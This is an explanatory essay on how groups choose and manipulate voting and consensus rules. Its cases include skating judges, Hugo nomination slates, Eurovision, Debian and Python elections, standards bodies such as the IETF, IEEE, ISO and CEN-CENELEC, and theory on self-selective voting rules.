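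Napoleon's part is less clear than the popular account suggests. The Institute had elected him by Borda's method, and in March 1800, as its president, he asked for a review of its balloting. Daunou wrote the review and turned against the method he had earlier recommended, complaining that the order of two candidates could depend on who else was standing. *Daunou’s Voting Rule and the Lexicographic Assignment of Priorities* (Barberà, Bossert and Suzumura, 2021) describes the rule he proposed instead, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, it removes any candidate who loses to every other and uses plurality among the rest.

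According to Barnett, the Institute kept using Borda's method for some elections and chose other methods for the rest. Stefansson writes that Napoleon got the method abolished in 1803, the year he reorganised the Institute. Whichever is right, the Institute had evidence of manipulation before it changed its rules, so Napoleon's intervention was not the only reason for the change.

### Figure skating

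In figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics, a Russian pair beat a Canadian pair by five judges to four. The French judge said that the head of the French federation had pressed her to favour the Russians in return for Russian support for a French couple in ice dancing. She later withdrew this, but the Olympic authorities gave the Canadians gold medals as well. Under the old rule, each judge's marks amounted to a ranking of the skaters and the majority decided the placings, so a deal over one vote could decide a medal.

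The International Skating Union, which governs the sport, responded by hiding which judge had given which mark, so that a judge who had promised a vote could no longer prove they had delivered it. From 2004 it also replaced the rankings with points. Each jump and spin has a set base value. Technical specialists identify which ones the skater performed, and judges grade how well the skater performed each one. The system drops the highest and lowest grades and averages the rest.

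Dropping the highest and lowest marks works better against one biased judge than against two, so it gives a biased judge a new reason to look for a partner. If eight of nine judges give a skater 8 and a compatriot gives 9, the 9 is dropped and the average stays at 8. If two judges give 9 and the other seven give 8, only one 9 is dropped and the average rises to 8.14.

Hiding which judge gave each mark does not seem to have reduced bias. Zitzewitz's *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* measured how much skaters gain from having a judge from their own country on the panel. This measure captures both national favouritism and vote trading, and it requires only the names of the judges on the panel, not the marks each one gave. The advantage rose slightly after the reforms. The data covered 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002 and 23 from 2002 to 2004, according to Science News' *Figure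 skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*. Several things changed at once, so the comparison can't show that anonymity made the bias worse. But it suggests that secrecy hindered outside critics at least as much as the judges making deals. The union ended anonymous judging in 2016.

Changing how figure skating picks its judges might have helped more. Zitzewitz also studied ski jumping, where judges favour their compatriots too. In ski jumping, the international federation chooses the Olympic judges and tends to choose the least biased. In figure skating, national federations choose them and, according to Dartmouth's *Ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (2014), pick the most biased. A skating judge who wants to return to the Olympics therefore has a reason to please the national federation, however the marks are combined.

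### The Hugo Awards

Members of the annual World Science Fiction Convention choose the winners of the Hugo Awards. Under the old rule, each member could nominate up to five works in a category, and the five works with the most nominations became finalists. Most members' nominations were spread over many works, so a fairly small group that agreed on the same five could fill every place. In 2015, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, two campaigns by people who thought the awards had become too left-wing, published lists of works to nominate. Anyone could buy a membership and nominate, and the campaigns' choices filled every place in several categories. In the final vote, members voted for no award in five categories.

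Fans designed a new Hugo nomination rule, E Pluribus Hugo, in a public discussion on a blog. Sutherland (2015) posted the draft in *Discussing Specific Changes to the Hugo Nomination Election* after a couple of thousand comments, and Quinn and Schneier (2016) set out the theory in *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs*. The rule gives each nominator one point per category, divided equally among the works on their ballot. Each round compares the two works with the fewest points and eliminates the one on fewer ballots. If works tie, more than two can be at risk. Each ballot that named the eliminated work then has its point redivided among its remaining works.

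Suppose there are three places to fill. A slate of 24 people nominates S1, S2 and S3. Two other people nominate only S1, and one nominates only S2. Another 20 people each nominate A and a personal favourite that nobody else names, and 18 do the same with B. The old rule would make S1, S2 and S3 the finalists. The points under the new rule are:

| Work | Ballots | At the start | Personal favourites gone | S3 gone | S2 gone |
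|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 26 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 26 |
| S2 | 25 | 9 | 9 | 13 | – |
| S3 | 24 | 8 | 8 | – | – |
| A | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 18 | 9 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The 38 personal favourites have half a point each and are eliminated first, so A and B now get a whole point from each of their supporters. Each slate voter's point is still split three ways, so S2 and S3 have the fewest points, and S3 is eliminated because it is on fewer ballots. Each slate voter's point is now split two ways. S1 and S2 have the fewest points, and S2 is eliminated. The finalists are S1, A and B. The slate works were matched against each other for elimination because the same people nominated all of them.

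The count treats all ballots alike, so nobody has to decide which ones belong to a slate. A slate can still win a larger share of the finalist places than its share of the voters, contrary to the claim of solarbird (2015), a blogger who supported the change. In the category examined in File 770's *Analyzing EPH*, the slate would still have taken four of the five places, even though 71% of the ballots had almost nothing to do with it. The rule can concentrate a nominator's point on a popular work only if the nominator named one, and only 24% of the nominators outside the slate had named any of the five most popular non-slate works.

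Changes to the awards' constitution must pass at two successive annual conventions. E Pluribus Hugo passed in 2015 and 2016 and was first used at Worldcon 75 in 2017. The old rule still applied in 2016, and a slate again won many of the places. A separate change raised the number of finalists to six but left each nominator with five choices. The slates faded after 2017. The new count probably helped, but members had also shown twice that they would rather give no award than honour most of the slate's works.

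The Hugos later had problems that no formula for counting nominations could have prevented. In 2023, when the convention was in Chengdu, administrators excluded several eligible nominees, and leaked emails showed that some administrators had screened nominees for content that might offend the Chinese authorities. In 2024, the organisers in Glasgow threw out 377 votes after a report that someone had paid for people's memberships in return for their support.

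### Eurovision

The Eurovision Song Contest has had trouble with both its professional juries and its public vote. In 2022 the organiser, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), found irregular voting patterns among six national juries, and from 2023 it let the public alone decide the semi-finals. In May 2025, Israel won the public vote and came second overall after the jury votes were added. *What are Eurovision's new voting rules following allegations of Israeli government 'interference'?* (2025) reports that several countries then asked for an audit.

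The EBU announced new rules that November. Eurovision Ireland's *ESC26 voting changes announced ahead of Vienna* (2025) describes consultation with the member broadcasters and a review by an independent adviser. According to Daily Sabah's *EBU reshapes Eurovision voting to restore audience trust*, the limit on a viewer's votes fell from 20 to 10 per payment method. Juries returned to the semi-finals with seven members instead of five, including at least two aged 18 to 25. RTÉ's *Eurovision unveils major voting rules changes for 2026* adds that broadcasters and artists may not take part in outside campaigns that could affect the vote, including government campaigns.

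The lower limit weakens determined supporters most. If 1,000 people cast 20 votes each for one song and 15,000 people cast one vote each for another, the first song wins by 20,000 to 15,000. With a limit of 10, it loses by 10,000 to 15,000. But the limit doesn't stop a campaign from recruiting more voters, which is also a problem for public leaderboards where users vote for AI models. The ban on campaigns addresses recruitment more directly, but it applies only to broadcasters and artists, so a government can still advertise on its own.

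The contest's director, Martin Green, called the 2025 result "valid and robust", so the EBU changed the rules without conceding that anything had gone wrong. In December 2025 its members decided that the new safeguards were enough to go ahead without a separate vote on Israel's participation. Broadcasters from Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Iceland then boycotted the 2026 contest in Vienna. Their main objection was to the war in Gaza, which no change to the voting could have resolved.

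### Debian and Python

Debian is a free operating system whose volunteer developers vote on policy and elect a leader. They changed their voting method because they saw faults in the text of their constitution. In December 2000 a developer, Raul Miller, proposed a correction but withdrew it so that a committee could study the problem. The committee recommended a Condorcet method, and Debian's *Constitutional Amendment* (2003) records that developers voted on it in June 2003. That vote used the old procedure, and three days after the call for votes, developers were still explaining to one another how it applied.

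Debian's method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the majorities run in a circle, it drops the weakest and repeats the check. In the earlier example of 100 ballots, supporters of C could create a circle by pretending to prefer A to B. The method would then drop the narrowest majority, C's win over A by 60 to 40, and elect A, the option that C's supporters like least. The method is also "clone-proof": nobody can help or hurt an option by adding a near copy of it. This matters to Debian because developers can add amended versions of a proposal to the ballot. The Institute's electors could have exploited Borda's method by adding near copies.

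The 2003 text accidentally raised the majority that Debian's technical committee needed to overrule a developer. A ratio of three votes to one had been enough, but the new wording required a ratio strictly greater than that, so on a committee of eight, six votes to two no longer sufficed. Debian's *Constitutional Amendment* (2015) corrected the mistake.

In 2018, after Guido van Rossum stepped down as leader of the programming language Python, its developers had to choose a method for voting on several proposals for how to govern the project. A draft of *PEP 8001* (Cannon, Heimes and colleagues, 2018) specified ranked-choice voting, but some developers objected, so the organisers held a poll on the method. Peters (2018), in *If you care about the voting method, please vote ; -)*, noted that some people objected to the poll too, because it used a form of approval voting, and joked that there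 was no time to pursue the "infinite regress".

A poll in the discussion *Python Governance Electoral System* showed 86% support for a Condorcet method, with ranked-choice voting the least popular option. Only 25 of the 65 developers with accounts on the site took part, according to a later message in Peters's thread. One developer who hadn't voted complained that nobody had said the poll might change the plan. Brett Cannon, who had suggested the poll, replied in the same thread that it was never binding and that a close result would have changed nothing. So the organisers made the decision, and they followed the poll's lopsided result.

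That December, 62 of the 94 eligible developers voted, and a proposal for an elected steering council beat each of its six rivals head-to-head. Nathaniel Smith, who had led the objections to ranked-choice voting, wrote the proposal with Donald Stufft, who had written a long comparison of the alternatives. They could not have known how the ballots would fall, and nothing suggests that they wanted a Condorcet method to help their own plan. But according to *An update on Python's governance*, the deadline for proposals was 1 November, and Cannon changed the method the next day, when developers could already have had a favourite.

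### Changing a rule before or after a scandal

Reformers who act after an abuse can test a new rule on real ballots. Sasquan's *E Pluribus Hugo* (2015), a presentation at that year's convention, applied the new count to the 2013 nominations for best novel. The File 770 analysis added an invented slate to the 2014 nominations to see how large the slate had to be to succeed. Debian's developers relied more on proofs about their method. Its wording would make it harder for the technical committee to overrule a developer, which the proofs could not show.

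But after a scandal everyone also knows whom a new rule will hurt, and people focus mostly on the latest abuse. The skating union concentrated on stopping secret deals and made bias harder for outsiders to detect. The EBU took juries out of the semi-finals after a problem with juries, and brought them back after complaints about the public vote. The Hugos' second vote gave members a year to reconsider, but also allowed another year of slates.

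In the *PEP 8001* discussion, one of Python's developers argued that no voting method would please everybody, and that it was enough to find one whose result people would accept. The developers could agree on that standard because nobody had yet lost under the rule. Agreeing on it would have been harder after a disputed vote.

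## How do standards bodies decide what counts as agreement?

Python's developers wanted a result that people would accept, but they still chose it by counting ballots. Organisations that write technical standards, which specify how to build products so that they are safe or work together, usually aim for consensus instead. They rarely mean unanimity. Each organisation has its own test of how much disagreement is too much, and companies with a product at stake have learned to exploit these tests.

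### Rough consensus at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's basic protocols, tries not to vote. It has no formal members, so nobody could say who was entitled to vote. In 1992, the computer scientist David Clark summed up its approach as rejecting "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how this is supposed to work.

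If the chair of a working group asks whether everyone is happy with a proposal, somebody will always object. Resnick advises asking instead whether anyone can't live with it, and why. The group may then change the proposal, persuade the objector that the problem is minor, or decide that fixing it isn't worthwhile. In the last case somebody is still unhappy, so the consensus is only rough. The chair can declare rough consensus only if the group has properly considered the objection and can explain why it isn't acting on it.

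In meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an option. Humming gives the chair a rough idea of where to start the discussion and reminds everyone that the number of supporters doesn't settle the matter. Resnick warns that the wording and order of the questions can strongly affect the result, and complains that some chairs treat the loudest hum as the winner. Final decisions are supposed to be made on the mailing list.

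Two deliberately extreme examples show how little the number of people on each side should matter. In one, 100 people support a protocol and a few object that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the objection, there is no consensus. In the other, five experts have answered a sixth expert's objection and settled on a design. The sixth then recruits 100 people, mostly coworkers, to post messages against it. If they give no new reasons when the chair asks, the chair can still declare consensus for the design.

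This makes it hard to win by recruiting supporters. But it drops one of May's conditions for majority rule, that all participants count alike, and somebody must judge which objections are well informed. The chair judges first, and an unhappy participant can then appeal to the area director who oversees the group, to the IETF's steering group and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. A committee of volunteers drawn at random chooses most of the members of these two bodies, so a company would find it difficult to control every stage. But Resnick admits that an appeal in the second example would be extremely hard to sort out.

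IETF participants have also disagreed about what rough consensus means. Guidelines from 1994 said that the "dominant view" should generally prevail and let groups identify it by ballot. A 1998 version added that 51% was not enough and 99% was more than enough. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) objected that Resnick's draft was changing IETF practice while claiming to clarify it. The published version of the draft acknowledges that its view differs from some earlier descriptions. A chair can therefore find some authority for either considering or ignoring numbers.

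The method struggles when two large groups each have a reason to hold out. In 2013 an IETF working group had to choose a video format that every browser would support for calls. Google and its allies wanted VP8, while several other large companies wanted H.264, and much of the argument was about patents. A hum that November showed no consensus for either. The chairs proposed ranked-choice voting, but participants would not agree to a vote. A year later the group decided that browsers must support both formats.

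Requiring browsers to support both video formats looks a lot like what Resnick calls "horse-trading", in which each side stops objecting to the other's proposal and both go in. It let browsers exchange video but made more work for everyone who builds one. More discussion was unlikely to produce a better answer, because the two sides had different commercial interests and no test could show that one format was right. A minority with a technical objection, such as that a protocol congests the network, is in a much stronger position because somebody can check the claim. Without such a check, consensus favours people who can afford to keep attending, often because their employers pay them to.

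### The packed meeting behind Allied Tube

The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, did count votes, and steel companies used this to keep a competitor's product out of the association's electrical code. Quimbee's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* explains that many state and local governments adopted the code almost unchanged, and many contractors and inspectors would not accept products that did not meet it. In 1980, Indian Head proposed that the code permit its plastic tubing for electrical wires, which competed with steel tubing. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then went to the annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could reject it.

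Anyone could join the association and vote. According to the oral argument before the US Supreme Court, Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, brought 155 new members to the meeting, including employees, sales agents and a sales director's wife. Other steel companies' recruits brought the group's total to 230 votes. The companies spent more than $100,000 on the effort and told their recruits where to sit and how to vote.

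The meeting rejected the tubing by 394 to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other members favoured it by 390 to 164. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. The next edition of the code, in 1984, allowed the tubing in buildings of up to three storeys, so the vote mainly delayed the product, which was what the steel companies had paid for.

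Indian Head sued under antitrust law and won $3.8 million in damages, which the law triples. Allied argued that it deserved the protection companies have when they lobby a government, because so many governments adopted the code. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Nobody had elected the association's members, and many of them had a financial interest in restricting competition. Companies could still try to persuade an association with evidence, but they risked liability if they filled it with voters who shared their economic interest. The decision was 7 to 2, according to Ballotpedia, and the two dissenters worried that the threat of lawsuits would discourage companies from helping to write standards.

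The association now lets people vote at its technical meeting only if they joined at least 180 days earlier. This stops a company from recruiting voters shortly before the meeting, once it knows which proposals are on the agenda.

US government policy also sets conditions for consensus. A 1995 law tells federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where practical, and the White House budget office defines these bodies in Circular A-119, revised in 2016. A body must be open to interested parties and balance their interests so that none dominates. It must also offer an impartial appeal and due process, including adequate notice and a fair way to resolve conflicting views. The circular defines consensus as general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity, reached after fair consideration of comments and objections.

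The circular sets no percentage. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits many American standards bodies, is more specific about balance. For safety standards, it says that no category of interest, such as manufacturers, should normally hold more than a third of the seats on the body that decides. The fire association's expert panels already had balanced membership in 1980, but the steel companies won because an unbalanced meeting could overrule the panel.

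### Votes for people or for companies

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes standards for Wi-Fi and much other equipment. Its standards groups can give votes to individuals or to entities, usually companies. In the groups that write networking standards, a technical decision needs 75% approval, and individuals normally earn a vote by attending meetings. They are supposed to use their own technical judgment, whoever employs them, but a company can gain more votes by sending more employees or hiring more consultants.

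This caused trouble in the 802.20 group, which was working on mobile broadband. Qualcomm had bought Flarion, whose technology was a leading candidate for the standard. Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard* reports that Qualcomm held an estimated two thirds to three quarters of the votes by early 2006. In January of that year, an Intel engineer complained that at least 20 consultants were voting as a bloc for Qualcomm. IT World Canada adds that the group's chair, who was supposedly an independent consultant, disclosed that he also worked for Qualcomm.

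Qualcomm's rivals also had a stake in the outcome. Fierce Network reports that Qualcomm accused Intel and Motorola of stalling the group because its standard threatened the competing mobile WiMAX technology. The group had faced appeals from the beginning, and four were pending when the IEEE began its inquiry, according to IEEE-SA's *Invitation for submissions for consideration in the investigation of the IEEE 802.20* (2006). A right of appeal protects a minority from a dominant company, but a minority that wants no standard can use it to delay. In this case there was evidence of both dominance and delay. Because the chair had ties to Qualcomm, the group had nobody in charge whom both sides could trust to tell a serious objection from a delaying tactic.

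The IEEE's standards board suspended the 802.20 Working Group on 8 June 2006. In *Status of 802.20*, Steve Mills (2006) set the suspension to last until 1 October and cancelled two meetings. TMCnet reported that in September the board announced new officers, new committees to handle ballots and stricter rules on disclosing affiliations. The minutes of the IEEE 802.20 Working Group (2006), which include members' affiliation statements, show that a new chair reminded members in November of the rules against dominance.

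Disclosure was apparently not enough. On 17 July 2007, the committee overseeing the group changed how the group voted, according to O'Reilly's *IEEE 802.20 Mobile-Fi*. Murph (2007) reports that each entity got one vote, and that the committee's chairman hoped this would help deliver the standard on time.

Switching from individual to company votes makes a large difference. Suppose 70 of a group's 100 members work for one company and the other 30 work for 14 other companies. When individuals vote, the first company can block any proposal and needs only five outsiders to pass its own. When companies vote, it has one of 15 votes and needs 11 other companies to pass a proposal. The IEEE approved an 802.20 standard in 2008, but by then the market had moved to other technologies, and the standard never caught on.

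Voting by company stops a firm from gaining votes by sending more staff, but the firm can still get its business partners to join, as happened in Sweden a few weeks after the IEEE made its change.

### Office Open XML at ISO

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives each country one vote, through a national standards body. It defines consensus much as the American definition does, as general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues from any important part of the interests concerned. After committees have looked for such agreement, countries vote on the draft. At least two thirds of the votes from participating members, the countries that commit to working on the subject, must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all national votes may be against. Abstentions don't count.

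A standard needs strong support from the countries that do most of the work, and a large enough minority of all voting countries can block it. The system assumes that countries become participating members because they want to do the work.

Microsoft's Office Open XML, the file format of its new Office software, tested this assumption. ISO had approved a rival format, OpenDocument, in 2006, and some governments were starting to require open standards for their documents, so Microsoft had a lot to gain from approval. The format's specification, about 6,000 pages long, entered a fast-track procedure with a five-month ballot, run jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

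Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007) gives the number of eligible countries as 104, of which 41 were participating members. About a quarter of these 41 had taken that status only in the months before the ballot, and most of the newcomers voted yes. The format still failed both tests in September 2007, then passed both the following March:

| Test | Requirement | September 2007 | March 2008 |
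|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | At least two thirds | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| All national votes against | At most a quarter | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

The first ballot was further from success than the second row suggests. One fewer vote against would have kept the no votes within the limit of a quarter, but the format also needed five participating members to switch to yes. If at least three of the 17 yes votes came from newcomers, most of the older members that took a side voted no. Leenaars (2007), in *ooXML*, wondered how many more countries would join before the next round. The new members also disrupted other work. A ballot was valid only if at least half of the participating members voted, and by October the subcommittee for document formats was struggling to pass anything because many newcomers did not vote.

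The contest also took place inside the national bodies. More than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee just before its vote in August 2007, and the committee voted 25 to 6 for the format. Microsoft then admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support if they joined and voted yes, which it said was against its policy. The Swedish institute annulled the vote, but the reason it gave was that one participant had voted twice. There was no time for another vote, so Sweden abstained. If Sweden had voted yes, the format would still have failed, with only 18 of 33 participating members in favour.

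Opponents also recruited support. EDRi's *OOXML* mentions an online petition with more than 45,000 signatures against the format, though signatures had no formal weight.

The failed ballot led to a serious effort to answer objections. According to ISO (2008), countries had sent in 3,500 comments, which raised just over 1,000 separate issues. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008. They discussed the issues that countries considered most important and voted on most of the others without discussion. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes, before a complete corrected text was available.

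In Norway, most of the national committee opposed the format, but the standards body's managers switched the country's vote from no to yes. Thirteen of the committee's 23 members later resigned. ISO's ballot counted Norway as one country in favour, so the international result did not show the disagreement within the committee.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, and ISO and the IEC rejected their appeals that August. The two organisations later brought the fast-track procedure closer to the ordinary one, in which countries vote on a revised text instead of changing their votes on the old one. This change addresses voting on unseen corrections, but does little about countries that join for one ballot or national bodies that overrule their own experts.

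### Standards for the EU's AI Act

European standards bodies, by contrast, have recently made a final vote optional for standards with unusual legal force. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems in areas such as hiring and law enforcement as "high-risk", but leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Once the Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

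JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards. They cover matters such as risk management, logging and cybersecurity, and do not settle whether a standards body should ever set the rule for combining annotators' preferences. They were due by August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported in April that the work would continue into 2026. The organisations told the Council of the EU in a presentation that consensus takes time and that many of the experts who had joined were new to writing standards.

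Normally a draft goes to a public enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote. The committee revises the draft in response, and national bodies then hold a formal vote on the final text. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then passed its enquiry, it could become a standard without a formal vote, and comments from the enquiry would be held for the next version.

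MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people involved opposed the move. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) also reported on the measures. Unions and consumer groups can take part in the work but cannot vote in the ballots, so they depend heavily on the committee's duty to answer their comments.

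CEN and CENELEC replied that working groups would still see the drafts before the enquiry, that the enquiry would be open to everyone, and that the measures were temporary. Those safeguards keep outsiders informed, but the shortcut still weakens a national body that likes most of a draft and sees one serious fault. Under the usual procedure, its comment can lead to a correction before the final vote, but under the shortcut it has to vote against the whole draft or accept the fault until the next version. Resnick would call that an unaddressed objection, even if a large majority supported the draft.

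There was a real reason to hurry, since companies faced legal duties without the standards that would explain how to meet them. But even the faster schedule would have missed the deadline, because the boards were aiming for the last quarter of 2026 and the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply that August. The EU then postponed those duties, which removed much of the reason for skipping a vote. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delayed standards among the reasons for the change, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the new dates as December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for the rest.

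The first of the standards, EN 18286, covers how providers of high-risk systems should run a quality management system. It may not have needed the shortcut. A catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, which suggests that national bodies did get a final say. Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first parts of a larger set that will include standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

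A separate dispute concerns who writes the standards. In July 2025, before the boards adopted the shortcut, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and that the public could not see the experts' affiliations or the minutes of their meetings. The European Commission replied that it monitors the work closely and reviews every standard before citing it. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. Yet the Commission had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts belonged to.

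In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of the standards is meaningful. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman publicised suggestions for making the process more open. The Commission's review can catch a standard that falls short of the law, but many different standards could comply, and a dominant company could still influence which of them the committee writes. The IEEE made 802.20's members declare their affiliations for this reason. Without similar information about JTC 21, outsiders can't tell whether the campaigners are right.

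## Can a group choose its voting rule without already having one?

CEN and CENELEC could make a final vote optional because their technical boards already had the power to change the procedure. If a group without such a body votes on its first rule, it needs a rule for that vote too. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described this problem in their 1962 book on constitutions, *The Calculus of Consent*. They point out, in a passage quoted in *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000), that whatever rule is used for making constitutional choices, we can still ask, "How is the rule itself chosen?"

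Holding a vote doesn't help if people already know which option each rule would elect. In the example of 100 ballots, plurality elects A, the Borda count elects B and ranked-choice voting elects C. Voters who care only about the winner will therefore rank the rules in the same order as the options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Plurality | Borda count | Ranked-choice |
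| 35 | Ranked-choice | Borda count | Plurality |
| 25 | Borda count | Ranked-choice | Plurality |

These are the original ballots with new labels, so a plurality vote picks plurality, a ranked-choice vote picks ranked-choice voting and a Borda vote picks the Borda count. Each camp could say its rule had won a vote, and a further vote on how to hold the vote would produce the same three winners.

### Rules that vote themselves out

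This example makes the three rules look harder to replace than they are, because the menu contained exactly one rule for each option. Suppose the 100 voters use plurality and consider only one replacement, the Borda count. Sixty prefer B to A, so plurality loses by 60 to 40. Ranked-choice voting would lose to the Borda count by 65 to 35. The Borda count beats either rival in a two-way vote, but only because it happens to elect the Condorcet winner here.

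The Borda count fails too, on other ballots. In an example from *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025), three of five voters rank four options in the order XYZW and the other two rank them YZWX. Plurality elects X, while the Borda count elects Y by 12 points to 9. The three voters who prefer X to Y therefore prefer plurality to the Borda count. A Borda vote between only two rules is the same as a simple majority vote, so the Borda count selects plurality over itself.

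Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, asked which voting rules would select themselves when used to choose among rules, whatever the voters' preferences and the rival rules. The paper proves that, among rules that treat all options alike and elect any option that everybody ranks first, only dictatorships do.

The reason goes back to Arrow. Suppose a rule elects A and a rival rule would elect B. Choosing between the rules amounts to choosing between A and B, so a group that uses the first rule to decide will keep it only if it still elects A when B is the only other option. A rule that passes this test against every rival must keep the same winner whenever losing options are removed. This is a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and only a dictatorship can satisfy it along with the other conditions.

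In Condorcet's circle, a small example of the problem, three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. If a rule elects A, somebody can propose the rival rule "let the third voter decide", which elects C. Two of the three voters prefer C to A, so they would vote for the rival rule. Under any rule that settles two-way choices by majority, these voters would therefore replace their rule with a dictatorship.

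Koray's test compares a rule with any number of rivals at once, whereas most referendums offer one alternative to the existing system. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves that the number of rivals makes no difference, because a rule that passes the test against each rival alone also passes it against every set of them. There is an exception if the voters' preferences always produce a Condorcet winner. Electing that winner is then stable, because no rival rule can offer an option that a majority likes better, and it is the only stable rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally.

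Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, concede that the original test was too strong, because it makes a rule compete with absurd ones that no society would consider. They imagine a constitution that already bars inefficient rules, which can elect one option when everybody prefers another. Some rules other than dictatorships then always select themselves. The Borda count still does not, because dictatorships are efficient and therefore still allowed, and it loses to one of them on some ballots. Barring dictatorships as well would be reasonable, but somebody would have to write that into the constitution before the group chose its voting rule.

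All of this assumes that people judge a rule only by whom it elects. Koray and Slinko mention work in which the economist Nicolas Houy assumes the opposite, that people judge rules on their merits and might reject a dictatorship even when it would benefit them. Surveys of voters and politicians suggest that real opinions mix the two.

### Voting on a threshold before the issue is known

Barbera and Jackson set a weaker condition than Koray does, and their results are more encouraging. They consider a group that will choose between the status quo and a change, so its voting rule is just a threshold, the number of votes a change needs. The group keeps its existing threshold of s votes unless at least s members prefer the same alternative threshold. If no alternative has that much support, the existing threshold is self-stable.

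Suppose that in a committee of five, three members most want a threshold of 4 votes, two most want a threshold of 3, and each member likes other thresholds less the further they are from that member's favourite. If the threshold is 3, the three members who want 4 have enough votes to raise it. If it is 4, only the two who want 3 would change it, and they need four votes. The committee would therefore use simple majority to replace simple majority with a threshold of 4, which is self-stable.

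Members would have no reason to disagree like this if they already knew how they would vote on the issue. Suppose the threshold is four votes and three of the five members want a change. Lowering the threshold to three would also take four votes, and the other two members would refuse. If four members wanted the change, they could pass it without touching the threshold. Either way, a vote on the rule can't alter the outcome, much as in the example of 100 ballots.

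Barbera and Jackson therefore assume that members choose the threshold before they know what they will want. Each member has only a probability p of supporting the change when the time comes, independent of everyone else's. A member's chance of getting their way under a threshold of s is then:

p × (chance that at least s − 1 others support the change) + (1 − p) × (chance that at most s − 1 others support it)

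Members want the threshold that makes this as large as possible. Suppose a group of ten has six keen members, who each have a 99% chance of supporting the change, and four cautious members, who each have a 1% chance. If exactly three people support it, they are almost certainly all keen members, so any given keen member is slightly more likely to be against the change than for it. If exactly four people support it, a given keen member is probably one of them. Keen members therefore prefer a threshold of 4, and by the same reasoning cautious members prefer 8.

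Only thresholds of 7 and 8 votes are self-stable in this group. Under simple majority, which is 6 votes here, the six keen members would lower the threshold to 4, and the four cautious members could then raise it again.

Which thresholds are self-stable depends on how much the members differ from one another. If an odd number of members all have the same probability p of wanting change, simple majority is the only self-stable threshold. This holds even if p is just 1%, because each member is still more likely to be in the larger camp than in the smaller one. With two kinds of members, there is always at least one self-stable threshold, though it may not be simple majority.

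With three kinds of members, there may be no self-stable threshold. In Barbera and Jackson's example, three of five members have a p of 1/2, one has 3/8 and one has 3/16. Their favourite thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If the threshold is 3, the first three members vote to lower it to 2, and the other two then have enough votes to raise it back to 3. Ruling out thresholds below a simple majority guarantees that a self-stable threshold exists.

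Another remedy is to use a separate, usually higher, threshold for changing the rule. Barbera and Jackson write such a constitution as (s, S), where s applies to ordinary business and S to any change in s. The constitution is self-stable if no other ordinary threshold has the support of S members against s. In the committee of five, simple majority rule would survive if changing it took four votes, because only three members want to raise the threshold.

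The combination of a simple majority for ordinary business and unanimity for amendments is self-stable in every group. The more familiar combination, a simple majority for ordinary business and two thirds for amendments, is not always self-stable. Suppose 11 of 16 members each have a 99% chance of supporting change and the other five each have a 1% chance. The 11 would like to lower the ordinary threshold below a majority, and their votes are just enough to reach the two thirds needed to amend it.

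Barbera and Jackson study which rules last, and they say explicitly that they are not trying to determine which are best. In the committee of five, the higher amendment threshold preserves a rule that three members want to replace. The model also assumes that members decide independently, which is unrealistic where parties tell their members how to vote.

### California's two-thirds rule

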